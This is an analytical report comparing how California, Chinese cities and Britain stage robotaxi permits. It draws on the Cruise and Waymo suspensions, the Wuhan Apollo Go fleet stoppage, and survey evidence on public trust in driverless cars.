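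Cruise's passenger permits from the CPUC lapsed when its DMV permits did. On 1 December, the Commission ordered Cruise to show why it should not be penalised for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered a settlement in January 2024, and the Commission approved a penalty of $112,500 that June. The loss of the permits mattered far more than the penalty, which was trivial for a company owned by General Motors.

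Cruise returned to the road in Phoenix in spring 2024, first with people driving the cars manually and then with safety drivers supervising the automated driving system. It was repeating the steps that Waymo follows in a new city, even though its system had already carried paying passengers without a driver. Cruise never resumed driverless rides. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and the strength of the competition, and moved the technology into driver assistance for private cars. The suspension was one of several causes of the closure, and it set Cruise back by more than a year while Waymo kept expanding.

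### Waymo reaches the freeway

Waymo had permission to run driverless cars on California freeways seven years before it sold freeway rides to the public. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) reported that the DMV's first driverless testing permit, in October 2018, covered highways with 65 mph limits, by day and night.

In between, Waymo followed the usual steps, starting with specialists driving or supervising the cars. In early 2024 it began carrying employees on Phoenix freeways with no one at the wheel. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reported that Waymo had logged millions of freeway miles with employees and guests. It had also used closed courses and simulation for rare dangers such as complex merges, motorcyclists riding between lanes and breakdowns at high speed.

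Waymo began public freeway service on 12 November 2025 in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025), the rides were available at any hour, but Waymo first offered them to customers who had opted in to new features. Waymo later extended the service to Miami and Austin.

The first serious trouble came on 18 May 2026, when Waymo cars drove into active construction zones. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who wrote that his car had "blasted through cones", swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police, and that he had "felt utterly helpless". Waymo paused freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami, and the DMV imposed its own restrictions.

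In June, Waymo recalled about 4,000 robotaxis. For a fleet like this, a recall means a formal report to NHTSA and a software update, with no need for the cars to visit a dealer. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the filing described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides starting in late July.

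The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, officers slow the traffic behind them, usually to make room for work or a hazard ahead. Footage showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

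In both incidents, the car had to follow a temporary instruction over the ordinary rules of the road, as with the police officer's wave at the burst water main. At the closed junction, the likely failure was that a car would stop and not proceed. On the freeway, the cars kept going when they should have stopped or slowed. This is more dangerous, and California's measure for driverless cars would not record it, because a car that drives through a closure is not immobilized.

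### What the November order bars

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the order covers both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit and bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state.

| Waymo's driving | After 11 November 2026 |
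|---|---|
| Driverless public rides on California freeways | Barred |
| Driverless testing on California freeways, with or without employees aboard | Barred |
| Testing on California freeways with a specialist at the wheel | Not covered by the order; Waymo says it continues |
| Driverless rides and testing on California's surface streets | Allowed |
| Freeway rides in other states | Outside the DMV's authority; Waymo paused them itself |

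Some of the coverage blurred these distinctions. Potter mentioned only a change to the deployment permit, so readers could have assumed that Waymo might still send empty cars or its own staff onto the freeway. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the DMV had restricted Waymo from operating or testing its "autonomous vehicles" on freeways, which, read literally, would also cover a car with a safety driver. TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban* was more precise, specifying that Waymo must stop both operating and testing its driverless vehicles.

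*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo planned to keep testing with a "trained autonomous specialist" in the car. According to Potter, the specialists would sit behind the wheel. If Waymo moved them to the passenger seat, the trips would count as driverless testing, and the order would forbid them.

To resume freeway service, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV will review Waymo's corrective measures before deciding. It has set no timetable and published no passing threshold, such as a number of closures the cars must handle correctly. As of early December, it had not announced that freeway service could resume.

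### Waymo's reply

Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and described the episodes as largely isolated. It also suspended freeway rides everywhere else. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company still provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

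Waymo also has far fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, but that comparison excludes freeways, so it does little to address the DMV's concern. Even a freeway crash rate would leave out any times the cars entered a work zone without hitting anyone, including those when a road worker had to jump clear.

Waymo has a reasonable case. Freeways have no pedestrians, cyclists or cross traffic, and Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies the regulation of self-driving cars, called them in principle a simpler environment than local roads. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, sometimes drunk and at high speed. If Waymos enter them less often per mile, taking Waymos off the freeway could put more workers at risk, because some passengers will switch to cars with human drivers. Waymo could strengthen this argument by publishing how many closures its cars passed and how many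 they entered, along with a comparable estimate for human drivers.

Until then, the DMV's caution seems justified. Wansley also noted that the margin for error is much smaller at highway speed. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a Waymo at 65 mph carries nearly seven times as much energy as one at 25 mph and needs nearly seven times the distance to brake to a stop. That is especially dangerous for road workers who have little more than a row of cones to protect them.

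Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who studies automated vehicles, raised a different problem with the crash record. He warned that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the technology may now differ from what drove many of those miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). His warning applies to both favorable and unfavorable evidence. If the June update worked, the May incursions are weak evidence about the present software. The November incursions are much more relevant because they happened after the update.

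### Why one order was narrower

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A car dragged a pedestrian after a crash | Cars entered work zones; one tried to pass a traffic break |
| Harm | Serious injury | No injuries reported |
| What the DMV stopped | All driverless operation | Driverless operation on freeways |
| Did the DMV accuse the company of hiding facts? | Yes | Not in its published statement |
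| What the company did elsewhere | Paused all driving | Paused freeway rides |

The type of fault probably mattered as much as the difference in harm. Cruise's car had failed to recognize that a person was underneath it, which could happen on any street with pedestrians, so keeping the cars off one type of road would not have removed the danger. Waymo's incidents happened on freeways, which the DMV could separate from the rest of the service.

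Wansley pointed out that robotaxis also meet construction zones and police activity on city streets, where mistakes usually have milder consequences. The DMV removed the cars from the roads where such mistakes are most likely to kill, but left them on streets where they may make the same mistakes. That is a defensible way to limit the risk, although it does less to protect people working on city streets.

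The DMV's new rules also let it set targeted limits on a company's fleet size or on where, how fast and in what weather its cars can drive, according to a copy of the announcement in Sierra Daily News. A regulator that can only suspend a whole permit may hesitate to act when nobody was hurt, because doing so would stop hundreds of thousands of rides a week. With a narrower remedy, the DMV could act before anyone is hurt. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles, still considered the freeway order firmer than regulators' usual treatment of the industry.

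The order was also the DMV's second attempt to address the problem. After the May incidents, the department had combined restrictions with corrective action, and Waymo returned to the freeway about ten weeks later. The DMV cited the failure of those measures as a reason for the new order. A company should expect to provide more evidence when it has to fix the same problem again.

### Why the earlier stages missed both faults

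Cruise's fault appeared only after an unusual chain of events in which another car threw a person into the robotaxi's path, the person ended up underneath, and the software misjudged the type of impact. This was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of Cruise's driving. If such an event occurs once in five million miles, a company that drives the 100,000 test miles California now requires before driverless deployment has about a 2% chance of encountering one. The true rate is very uncertain because this estimate rests on a single event, but even if the rate were five times higher, the chance would be only about 10%.

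A safety driver would also have hidden the fault by keeping the car stopped before the software could pull over. Engineers could have found the fault in simulation, but only if they kept it running after the collision.

Empty-vehicle testing may even have given false reassurance. Each time an empty car touched something lightly and pulled over neatly, the manoeuvre looked safer, but none of those successes tested it with a person underneath. Cruise could have found the fault more cheaply on a closed course by pushing a dummy into the car's path and recording everything until the car came to rest. For faults this rare, engineers have to imagine the situation first, because if they wait for it to happen on the road, someone will get hurt.

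Waymo's fault is harder to excuse, since construction zones are an ordinary part of freeway driving. The company had driven on freeways for years, and its cars must have met many closures with specialists, employees and guests aboard. Testing may have missed the fault because specialists steered away before the software had clearly failed, or because the employee trips included too few difficult closures, such as those at night where workers are still putting out the cones. A later software release may also have handled closures worse than the version that passed the tests.

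Scale alone could explain much of this. Suppose the software wrongly entered one closure in 1,000. An employee programme that met 300 closures would have a 74% chance of entering none of them, while a public service that met 300 every week would enter one about every three weeks. The real numbers are unknown, but an uncommon fault can easily go unnoticed in a small programme and then occur repeatedly after the public launch.

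By the same arithmetic, if the June update had cut that rate to one in 4,000, the public service would have gone about 13 weeks between incursions on average, roughly the time between Waymo's return to the freeway in late July and the Burlingame incident. A partial fix could therefore have looked complete for most of the autumn.

The three cars at Burlingame also show how errors repeat across a fleet. When one human driver misreads a closure, the next may notice and stay out, but cars with the same software are likely to misread the same cones in the same way. Three entries on one night are therefore closer to one failure than to three independent ones. If the cars arrived several minutes apart, Waymo's staff might have been able to divert the second and third after the first drove in. Crews also plan many closures in advance, and a company that receives reliable lists of them can route its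 cars elsewhere, so the software doesn't have to interpret the cones.

Waymo's specialists can now collect more examples on the freeway, but whenever a specialist takes over before a closure, Waymo will have to simulate what the car would have done. By the rule of three, the cars would have to pass about 3,000 closures, real or simulated, without wrongly entering one to show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo could reach that number sooner by building closures on a test track, where it can let the car make a mistake because no one is behind the cones.

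## China and Britain: other ways to divide the stages

California has no permit for a stage between testing with a driver and what it counts as driverless testing. Beijing added two steps by letting companies move the test driver to the front passenger seat and then to the back seat before testing with no one aboard. In Britain, where the person sits matters less than whether someone, in the car or elsewhere, is ready to take over.

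### Beijing: one seat at a time

The internet company Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, and the self-driving start-up Pony.ai were the first to go through Beijing's permits. Both worked in Yizhuang, a southern suburb. The Beijing municipal government's plan for the city's self-driving zone, *北京市智能网联汽车政策先行区总体实施方案*, covers 225 square kilometres there, along with Daxing airport and about 143 km of expressways and other fast roads. Officials gave themselves two to three years to work out how to manage road testing, trial rides and commercial service.

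| When | Where the employee was | Cars and area |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Driver's seat | 60 sq km |
| April 2022 | Front passenger seat | First batch of 14 cars; 60 sq km |
| November 2022 | Back seat | Up to 10 cars for each company; 60 sq km |
| Winter of 2022–23 | Outside the car, monitoring remotely | 10 Pony.ai cars; 20 sq km |

Headlines such as the Associated Press's *China grants first driverless taxi permits to Baidu, Pony.ai* (2022) described the April 2022 step as driverless, although every car still had a supervisor in the front. Wei Dong, a Baidu vice-president, expected "fully driverless" cars, with no safety driver aboard, within six months. Six months later the supervisors were still in the cars, and in November China Daily reported that they had moved to the back seat.

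Permission to charge fares was separate from permission to leave the driver's seat empty. Electronics360's *Pony.ai, Baidu to test driverless robotaxis in Beijing, China* (2022) noted that the two companies could already charge for rides, but only with a safety driver. Xinhua, the state news agency, described the April permits as "pilot commercial operation", yet Baidu's first rides with an empty driver's seat were free and ran only from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., according to China Daily. As with Waymo in San Francisco later that year, the free rides were better evidence than the paid ones of what the car could do on its own.

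A safety driver has to prevent crashes, which takes a hand on the wheel and a reaction within a second or so, and get a stuck car moving again, which can wait a few minutes. A supervisor who has moved to the back seat can do little about a sudden danger, but at the burst water main, that supervisor could get out, sit down at the wheel and drive away. The back-seat stage therefore tests the software almost as hard as an empty car would, while keeping someone aboard to clear the lane and calm the passengers.

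The drawback is that remote recovery is still untested when the last employee leaves the car. Beijing seems to have allowed for this by starting with a smaller area. According to The Robot Report, Pony.ai's first empty cars were limited to 20 square kilometres, a third of the area where supervisors had been riding. California doesn't require a company to shrink its territory when it removes the driver, but the company must first have driven 50,000 miles there.

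Beijing limited the number of cars, whereas California sets a minimum distance and lets the fleet grow. Ten cars each driving 60 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in about 12 weeks, and Beijing left roughly seven months between the front-seat and back-seat permits, so its companies could have gathered plenty of experience at each step. But a cap of ten cars limits what anyone can learn about a large fleet, which later mattered a great deal in Wuhan.

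In March 2024, Beijing allowed several operators, again including Baidu and Pony.ai, to serve Daxing airport (People's Daily, *Robotaxis Get Green Light for Airport Run*, 2024). California's driverless pilot still barred airport trips then. A consultation draft of Beijing's self-driving law, *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例（征求意见稿）* (2024), would have confined the cars to areas and roads that the municipal government chose. In California, the company proposes its own operational design domain and the DMV decides whether to approve it.

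### Other Chinese cities

Other cities write their own rules under a national framework from three ministries, so the number and names of the stages vary. Wuxi's rules, *无锡市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则*, list three activities (road testing, trial carriage of people or goods, and commercial trial operation), each with or without a driver, and companies must work through them step by step. The "without a driver" category includes cars with a remote driver.

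Under Nanjing's draft rules, *南京市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用与商业化试点管理实施细则（试行）（征求意见稿）*, companies begin charging passengers in a separate stage, the commercial pilot, which comes between unpaid trial rides and full commercial operation. Guangzhou has a similar intermediate step. In October 2026 it gave the carmaker Xpeng a licence for "demonstration operations" of its driverless taxis. According to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026), Xpeng may carry paying passengers under this licence, but observers regard it as the last major test before approval for commercial service, so a company that charges fares in Guangzhou may not have finished the permit process.

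Experience in one city does not seem to exempt a company from testing in the next. Pony.ai received road-testing permits in Changsha on 30 November 2026 (Monika, 2026, *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha*), more than three years after it began running empty cars in Beijing.

### Apollo Go stops in Wuhan

Wuhan is Apollo Go's largest driverless operation in China. Its service area covers 3,000 square kilometres, 150 times the area of Pony.ai's first empty-vehicle tests in Beijing. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan stopped in the middle of the road and would not move. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) put the number at about a hundred. Police blamed a system failure and reported no injuries.

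FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) includes one passenger's account. The screen displayed an instruction to stay belted in and a notice that staff would arrive within about five minutes. No one had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. A support worker answered within seconds, blamed a network fault, offered a refund and agreed that the passenger could get out. The door opened normally.

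An industry source suggested that the cars had probably run a safety check and stopped as designed. If so, each had reached a minimal risk condition. Stopping is often the right response for a single car with a fault, but when a hundred cars stop at once, they become a hazard, and no company keeps a hundred recovery crews on standby. Ten crews, each taking 20 minutes per car including travel, would need more than three hours to clear them all.

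A ten-car trial could never have revealed this, however many miles it covered. A long driving record alone is poor protection against a fault in a system the whole fleet shares, because the fleet can drive for months before the system fails. By mid-2026, Apollo Go had recorded more than 240 million driverless kilometres (about 150 million miles).

Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan the next day. The city's transport bureau began investigating and pressed the company to fix its systems. Riders could book again from early August, but mainly in the suburbs, where traffic is lighter. The app accepted requests in Caidian district, but some riders waited a long time without getting a car. As of early September, Apollo Go had not published the cause of the failure or explained what it had changed.

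The consequences went beyond Baidu, as China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits for several months. In *Robotaxis en Chine*, Tessier (2026) linked the freeze to the Wuhan failure and reported that approvals had resumed by July, when Momenta, another self-driving company, received a test licence in Shenzhen. The same month, the ride-hailing company CaoCao began testing in Hangzhou with no safety operator in the car. Its cars took assignments only when designated stations triggered a request (Monika, 2026, *CaoCao begins Robotaxi testing without onboard safety operator on public roads*).

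These responses differed from California's treatment of Cruise. Users who reported the Wuhan restart were again calling driverless cars, so Apollo Go returned at the same stage in a smaller area. Resuming without safety drivers makes sense if the fault lay in the network, because drivers could have cleared the road that night but would not have repaired the shared system. The national freeze held back companies whose cars had not failed. That is reasonable only if their systems might share the weakness, which outsiders can't tell without knowing the cause.

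### British trials need someone ready to take over

Companies have long been able to test automated cars on British roads under existing law. The government's 2019 code of practice allows trials of any level of automation on any road if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a driver or operator is ready, able and willing to resume control. *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), official guidance for local authorities, specifies that this person may be "in or out of the vehicle". The driver or operator remains legally responsible, as any driver would be, so the government does not regard such a car as self-driving.

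In Britain, a car with no one aboard could still be in an ordinary trial if a remote driver was ready to take control. The same car would fall into the "without a driver" category in Wuxi and would need a driverless testing permit in California.

Britain has a separate scheme, called piloting, for cars that operate without a person ready to take over. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) excludes any vehicle that needs someone to control it, or to watch it so they can intervene immediately, while the automated driving system is on. Remote staff may only give the system advice.

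Tesla's first service in Austin would have been hard to classify under either scheme. A Tesla employee monitored the road from the passenger seat, so the service would not have counted as a pilot. But the employee could only stop the car or call for help, which may not count as being able to resume control. Britain would probably have required Tesla to put that employee behind the wheel.

To run a pilot, a company needs two approvals for the vehicle:

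- a vehicle special order, which exempts the car from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended;
- a place on the government's list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves.

If the car will carry passengers, the department also expects the company to apply for a third approval, an automated passenger service permit.

The Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves new vehicles, examines the company's safety case and supporting evidence, and carries out its own spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) handles the company's operations and the passenger permit, and inspectors visit before the service starts. This is much closer to what San Francisco's planners wanted than to what they got from the California DMV. But the British guidance sets no minimum mileage. It relies on the skill of the examiners,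 who had never approved a robotaxi service when the scheme began.

### A careful and competent driver

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets the long-term safety standard. Ministers must write principles designed to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads in Great Britain become safer overall because of them. An authorised car must also drive legally, which the Act defines as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. These provisions are due to come into force in the second half of 2027. Pilots must already meet nearly the same test, because the department's guidance requires a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" driver.

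Matching a careful and competent driver is the more demanding of the Act's two aims. A fleet could make roads safer by replacing average drivers and still be less safe than a careful and competent one. Waymo's comparison with average drivers would therefore be strong evidence that its cars make roads safer, but weaker evidence that they match a careful driver. Neither the Act nor the guidance gives a crash rate for the standard, so examiners will have to decide how much safer than average a careful driver is.

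### Who has to agree

The part of the Act covering passenger permits came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. A permit can last up to five years, but Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* gives about 12 to 18 months for the first pilots.

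English licensing authorities have a veto over robotaxis, which American cities have asked for but not received. If a service would need a taxi or private hire licence with a human driver, the government cannot issue a permit until every taxi licensing authority in the area consents. (A private hire vehicle is a pre-booked car, such as an ordinary Uber.) A service that resembles a bus needs consent from the body that controls the local bus network, if there is one. Ministers must consult highway authorities and emergency services but do not need their consent.

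The authority has six weeks to consent or refuse. If it doesn't reply, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. A refusal with written reasons ends the application, and the Act provides no specific appeal. The national agencies assess how well the car drives, so the authority doesn't have to. The Act doesn't list grounds for refusing. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses possible criteria for London, including road danger, congestion, accessibility and how the cars deal with emergency crews.

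In Britain, a company that wants to add vehicles later must ask for consent again, while in California it can expand its fleet by filing an update. However, a British authority's power is strongest before the service begins. If the cars then block buses, only the national government can suspend or withdraw the permit. This helps explain why the London committee wants Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, to issue and withdraw permits itself and to set limits on fleets (EconoTimes, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*, 2026).

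### Do fares matter in Britain?

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines an automated passenger service as one that carries passengers in a vehicle that is designed to travel autonomously or is used in a trial to develop such vehicles. The definition does not require payment, so a free public service falls under the same permit scheme as a paid one. Fares could still matter indirectly, because consent depends on whether a human-driven version of the service would need a taxi or private hire licence, and those licences cover vehicles for hire.

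The definition also includes trials with safety drivers, so a car operating under the permit is not necessarily driverless. For now, companies can also carry passengers under taxi, private hire or bus licences if they meet the terms, although the government expects to make the new permit effectively compulsory for self-driving services once the whole Act is in force.

In London, Uber and the British company Wayve used the older route, private hire licensing. TfL granted the licences for supervised trips in August 2026 (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*), and the rides began in early September. A photograph in Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows the driver with his hands ready to intervene. According to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, the private hire licence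 legally requires a human driver, and no one had used the new permit route.

The publicity was less clear. Early invitations to the launch party promised "autonomous rides in the city for the first time" (Kersley, 2026, *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*). Under the Act, a car is not travelling autonomously while someone monitors it in order to step in immediately, so these rides would not qualify. An Irish Times headline went further and called the cars driverless: *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026). Kersley blamed the lack of truly driverless taxis on technical problems and on disputes within TfL and City Hall. At the start of November, the Uber and Wayve cars still had licensed drivers.

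Baidu is at an earlier stage in London. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) reported in July that Baidu's Apollo Go service had begun road tests there with Uber and Lyft. Baidu plans to open the service to the public in 2027. It is again testing with someone ready to take over, years after it removed that person from its cars in China.

### What leads to a stricter review

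| | California | Beijing | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from the driver's seat to an empty car | One | Three | One |
| Employee moves to the front passenger seat | Driverless testing permit | A permit of its own in 2022 | Still a trial, if that person can take control |
| Empty car with a remote driver ready to take over | Driverless testing permit | Separate permit for cars with no one aboard | Still a trial |
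| Free rides for the public | Passenger permit from the CPUC | Trial stage | Passenger permit or an existing type of licence |
| Fares | Deployment permits from both agencies | Separate commercial stage | No separate permit |
| Can the city refuse? | No | Yes, it runs the scheme | Yes, if the service resembles a taxi |

Beijing used the most stages to remove the human from the vehicle. Its intermediate steps would have been useful to Cruise and Waymo engineers, who had to go from a person at the wheel to nobody aboard in a single regulatory step. But where the supervisor sits is only a rough measure of how much control they have. A front-seat supervisor with a brake pedal can do more than one with a telephone, so a regulator that copied these steps should also specify what the supervisor can operate.

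Britain's dividing line is the hardest to evade. A car does not qualify if it needs anyone to watch it and intervene at once, so a company cannot cross the line by moving an employee to another seat or another building. It is also the hardest line for the public to check, because a passer-by can see whether the driver's seat is empty but not whether somebody in an office is watching the car, ready to intervene.

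California and Britain differ most in how they treat fares. An empty car that delivers groceries for a fee needs a deployment permit in California. In Britain, the same car would need a vehicle special order and a place on the government's list, but it would not need a passenger permit, so it would not need the city's consent. If the car instead carried a passenger for free, California would allow the trip under a testing permit and a pilot permit from the CPUC, while in Britain TfL might have the power to stop it.

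## What the public says about empty cars and about riding in them

Most surveys about self-driving cars ask whether people would ride in one. The answers don't reliably show how people feel about an empty car driving past their home, because people can refuse a ride but can't avoid sharing the road with the cars. The few surveys that cover both suggest that Americans are about as uneasy near the cars as inside them. There is much less evidence on whether an employee aboard reassures people, and almost none on how pedestrians react to an empty driver's seat.

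Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reported that 71% of Americans would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and asked them, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" (Pew Research Center, 2026). The only other published question on the subject was whether they had ever ridden in one. A city council therefore can't use the 71% to judge whether residents would object to empty test cars.

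In a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, and six in ten were afraid to, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025). Kelley Blue Book gave the sample as 888 adults and added that 53% would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. Gizmodo reported Gallup's finding that only 6% of Americans thought US roads would be safer if every vehicle were fully driverless, a much more distant prospect than a few hundred robotaxis among human drivers.

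Some coverage also reports old survey results as if they were new. In March 2026, KPBS (2026) reported a study in which more than 62% of 4,631 adults said they would not want to ride in a driverless vehicle. As HealthDay noted, the survey was from late 2021, when Waymo's public driverless service covered only the Phoenix suburbs.

### Inside the car and near it

*America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. It found that 24.7% would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, 24.5% driving alongside one, and 22.0% walking or cycling near one. Only 16.1% would feel comfortable sharing a ride with strangers, so people seem to worry more about the other passengers than about whether they are inside or outside the car.

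YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 US citizens in May, also asked how safe people feel around human drivers.

| Role | Would feel unsafe with driverless cars | Would feel unsafe with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 61% | 12% | 49 points |
| Pedestrian in the city | 62% | 26% | 36 points |
| Driver in the city | 58% | 21% | 37 points |

Many people already feel unsafe on foot, but few feel unsafe as passengers, so removing the driver changes more for passengers. The first column of figures, read alone, makes riding and walking look equally frightening. Even so, 36 points is a large increase for pedestrians, who may never use the service.

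The survey question closest to the subject of empty cars is probably one about food delivery. Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* covered a 2026 survey by the market research company J.D. Power, in which 54% would trust a self-driving car with a food delivery and 31% with their child. Only 16% were willing to share the road with a driverless truck. The delivery question is mostly about the food, though, and someone could answer yes without wanting the car near a school.

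In three 2026 polls, more people opposed driverless vehicles than supported them. YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults in January whether cars with no human driver on board should be allowed on British roads, and 62% said no, while 20% said yes. Opposition was lower in the US, where YouGov asked in May about driverless taxis in people's own city or town. There, 51% were opposed and 31% in favour. In London, GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) found 42% of 1,053 residents opposed and 29% in favour in June, but that poll included a neutral option. When asked to choose up to three concerns, 48% of the Londoners chose the car's response to unexpected situations and 28% chose the absence of a human driver. These concerns overlap, since handling the unexpected is a large part of why people want a driver.

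None of these surveys' published questions covered how people would feel about a company testing empty cars in their neighbourhood. A council that wants to know would have to commission its own poll.

### Does an employee aboard reassure people?

The largest effect of having an employee aboard comes from a survey about buses. *Transit user perceptions of driverless buses* (Dong, DiScenna and Guerra, 2019) surveyed 891 members of the University of Pennsylvania's transit pass programme. Two-thirds were willing to ride a driverless bus with an employee aboard to monitor it and help passengers, but only 13% would ride without one.

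That gap of more than 50 points probably overstates the effect in a robotaxi. On a bus, the employee also offers some protection from other passengers, which matters if people most dislike sharing with strangers. The respondents were also predicting their reaction to something hardly any of them could have tried in 2019.

Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues gave 119 people in Berlin rides in an automated shuttle with a hidden steward (*Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*, 2020). They introduced the steward as a "minute-taker" so passengers would believe that nobody was supervising, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Passenger opinions of interactions with an automated vehicle* (2019). Since the steward was hidden from every passenger, the study can't show how much a visible one would have changed their trust. Telling a randomly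 chosen half of the passengers who the minute-taker was would have measured that difference.

The Berlin passengers pressed the emergency button on 28 of 62 test rides, just to see what the shuttle would do. People on a slow research shuttle probably feel freer to experiment than commuters do, but if passengers did the same on even 1% of robotaxi rides, a service with half a million rides a week would have 5,000 needless stops.

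A visible employee in the car may not always reassure passengers. *The Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance* (2020) describes a field test with a safety guard aboard, after which passengers estimated how much of the driving the car had done without the guard's help. Those who gave higher estimates tended to be less nervous, uncomfortable and afraid, with correlations between −0.32 and −0.38. The published p-values imply a sample of about 28 people, and only one of the three correlations was statistically significant. The cause could also run the other way, because relaxed passengers may assume the software is driving.

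Early supervision might build trust that lasts after the safety operator leaves. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), an interview study of 18 robotaxi users, participants trusted the cars more if companies had started in limited areas with safety operators aboard. This mildly supports Beijing's seat-by-seat approach, although people who already use robotaxis are the easiest to reassure.

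Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans want to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car if something goes wrong, and that people who had ridden in one were just as likely to want this. A company can't offer manual control in a Cybercab or a Zoox, which have no steering wheel. A passenger who tried to steer a robotaxi in traffic would probably make the ride less safe.

### Meeting the car on foot

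Studies of pedestrians are small, and few isolate the effect of an empty driver's seat. *A field study of pedestrians and autonomous vehicles* reports interviews with 32 people who had encountered Uber's test cars. People who viewed technology or Uber favorably tended to trust the cars more. But the cars had safety drivers, so the interviews can't show how people react when nobody is at the wheel.

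In a more realistic test, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, had 33 pedestrians meet Level 4 robotaxis at junctions without signals, in an area with a commercial service. An experiment of this size that compares each person before and after has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about half a standard deviation, but could easily miss smaller ones.

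The Berlin passengers expected to be more careful when crossing in front of an automated shuttle, because they could not make eye contact with a driver. But they expected other people to test the shuttles by stepping out, because the shuttles drove so cautiously. In the survey by Batur and Pendyala, about one American in five said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. People who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely to say this as those who had not. If pedestrians do cross more readily as the cars become familiar, robotaxis will have to brake more often, which could add to the rear-end crashes that are already Waymo's main weakness.

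Researchers could measure the effect of the empty seat by driving the same car past the same crossing, sometimes with a person visible at the wheel and sometimes without, and timing how long pedestrians wait. Without such a comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of the missing driver from that of the roof sensors, the company's logo and the way the car drives.

The best evidence about people outside the cars comes from *Trust in the wild* (Guirado, Oum and colleagues, 2026), a San Francisco Bay Area survey of 376 robotaxi passengers and 435 pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who had encountered the cars without riding in them. Between 43% and 45% of the people outside trusted the cars to be safe, compared with 82% of passengers. Malfunctions worried 63% of pedestrians and cyclists but 45% of passengers. The survey does not separate encounters with empty cars from encounters with occupied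 ones.

### Why riders trust the cars more

Every survey that compares riders with other people finds a large gap between their views. InTransition's *Safety Ranks #1 for Consumers of Robotaxis* reported a similar gap from a 2024 J.D. Power study.

| Survey | Measure | Riders | Non-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
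| Guirado and colleagues | Trust the cars to be safe | 82% | 43% to 45% |
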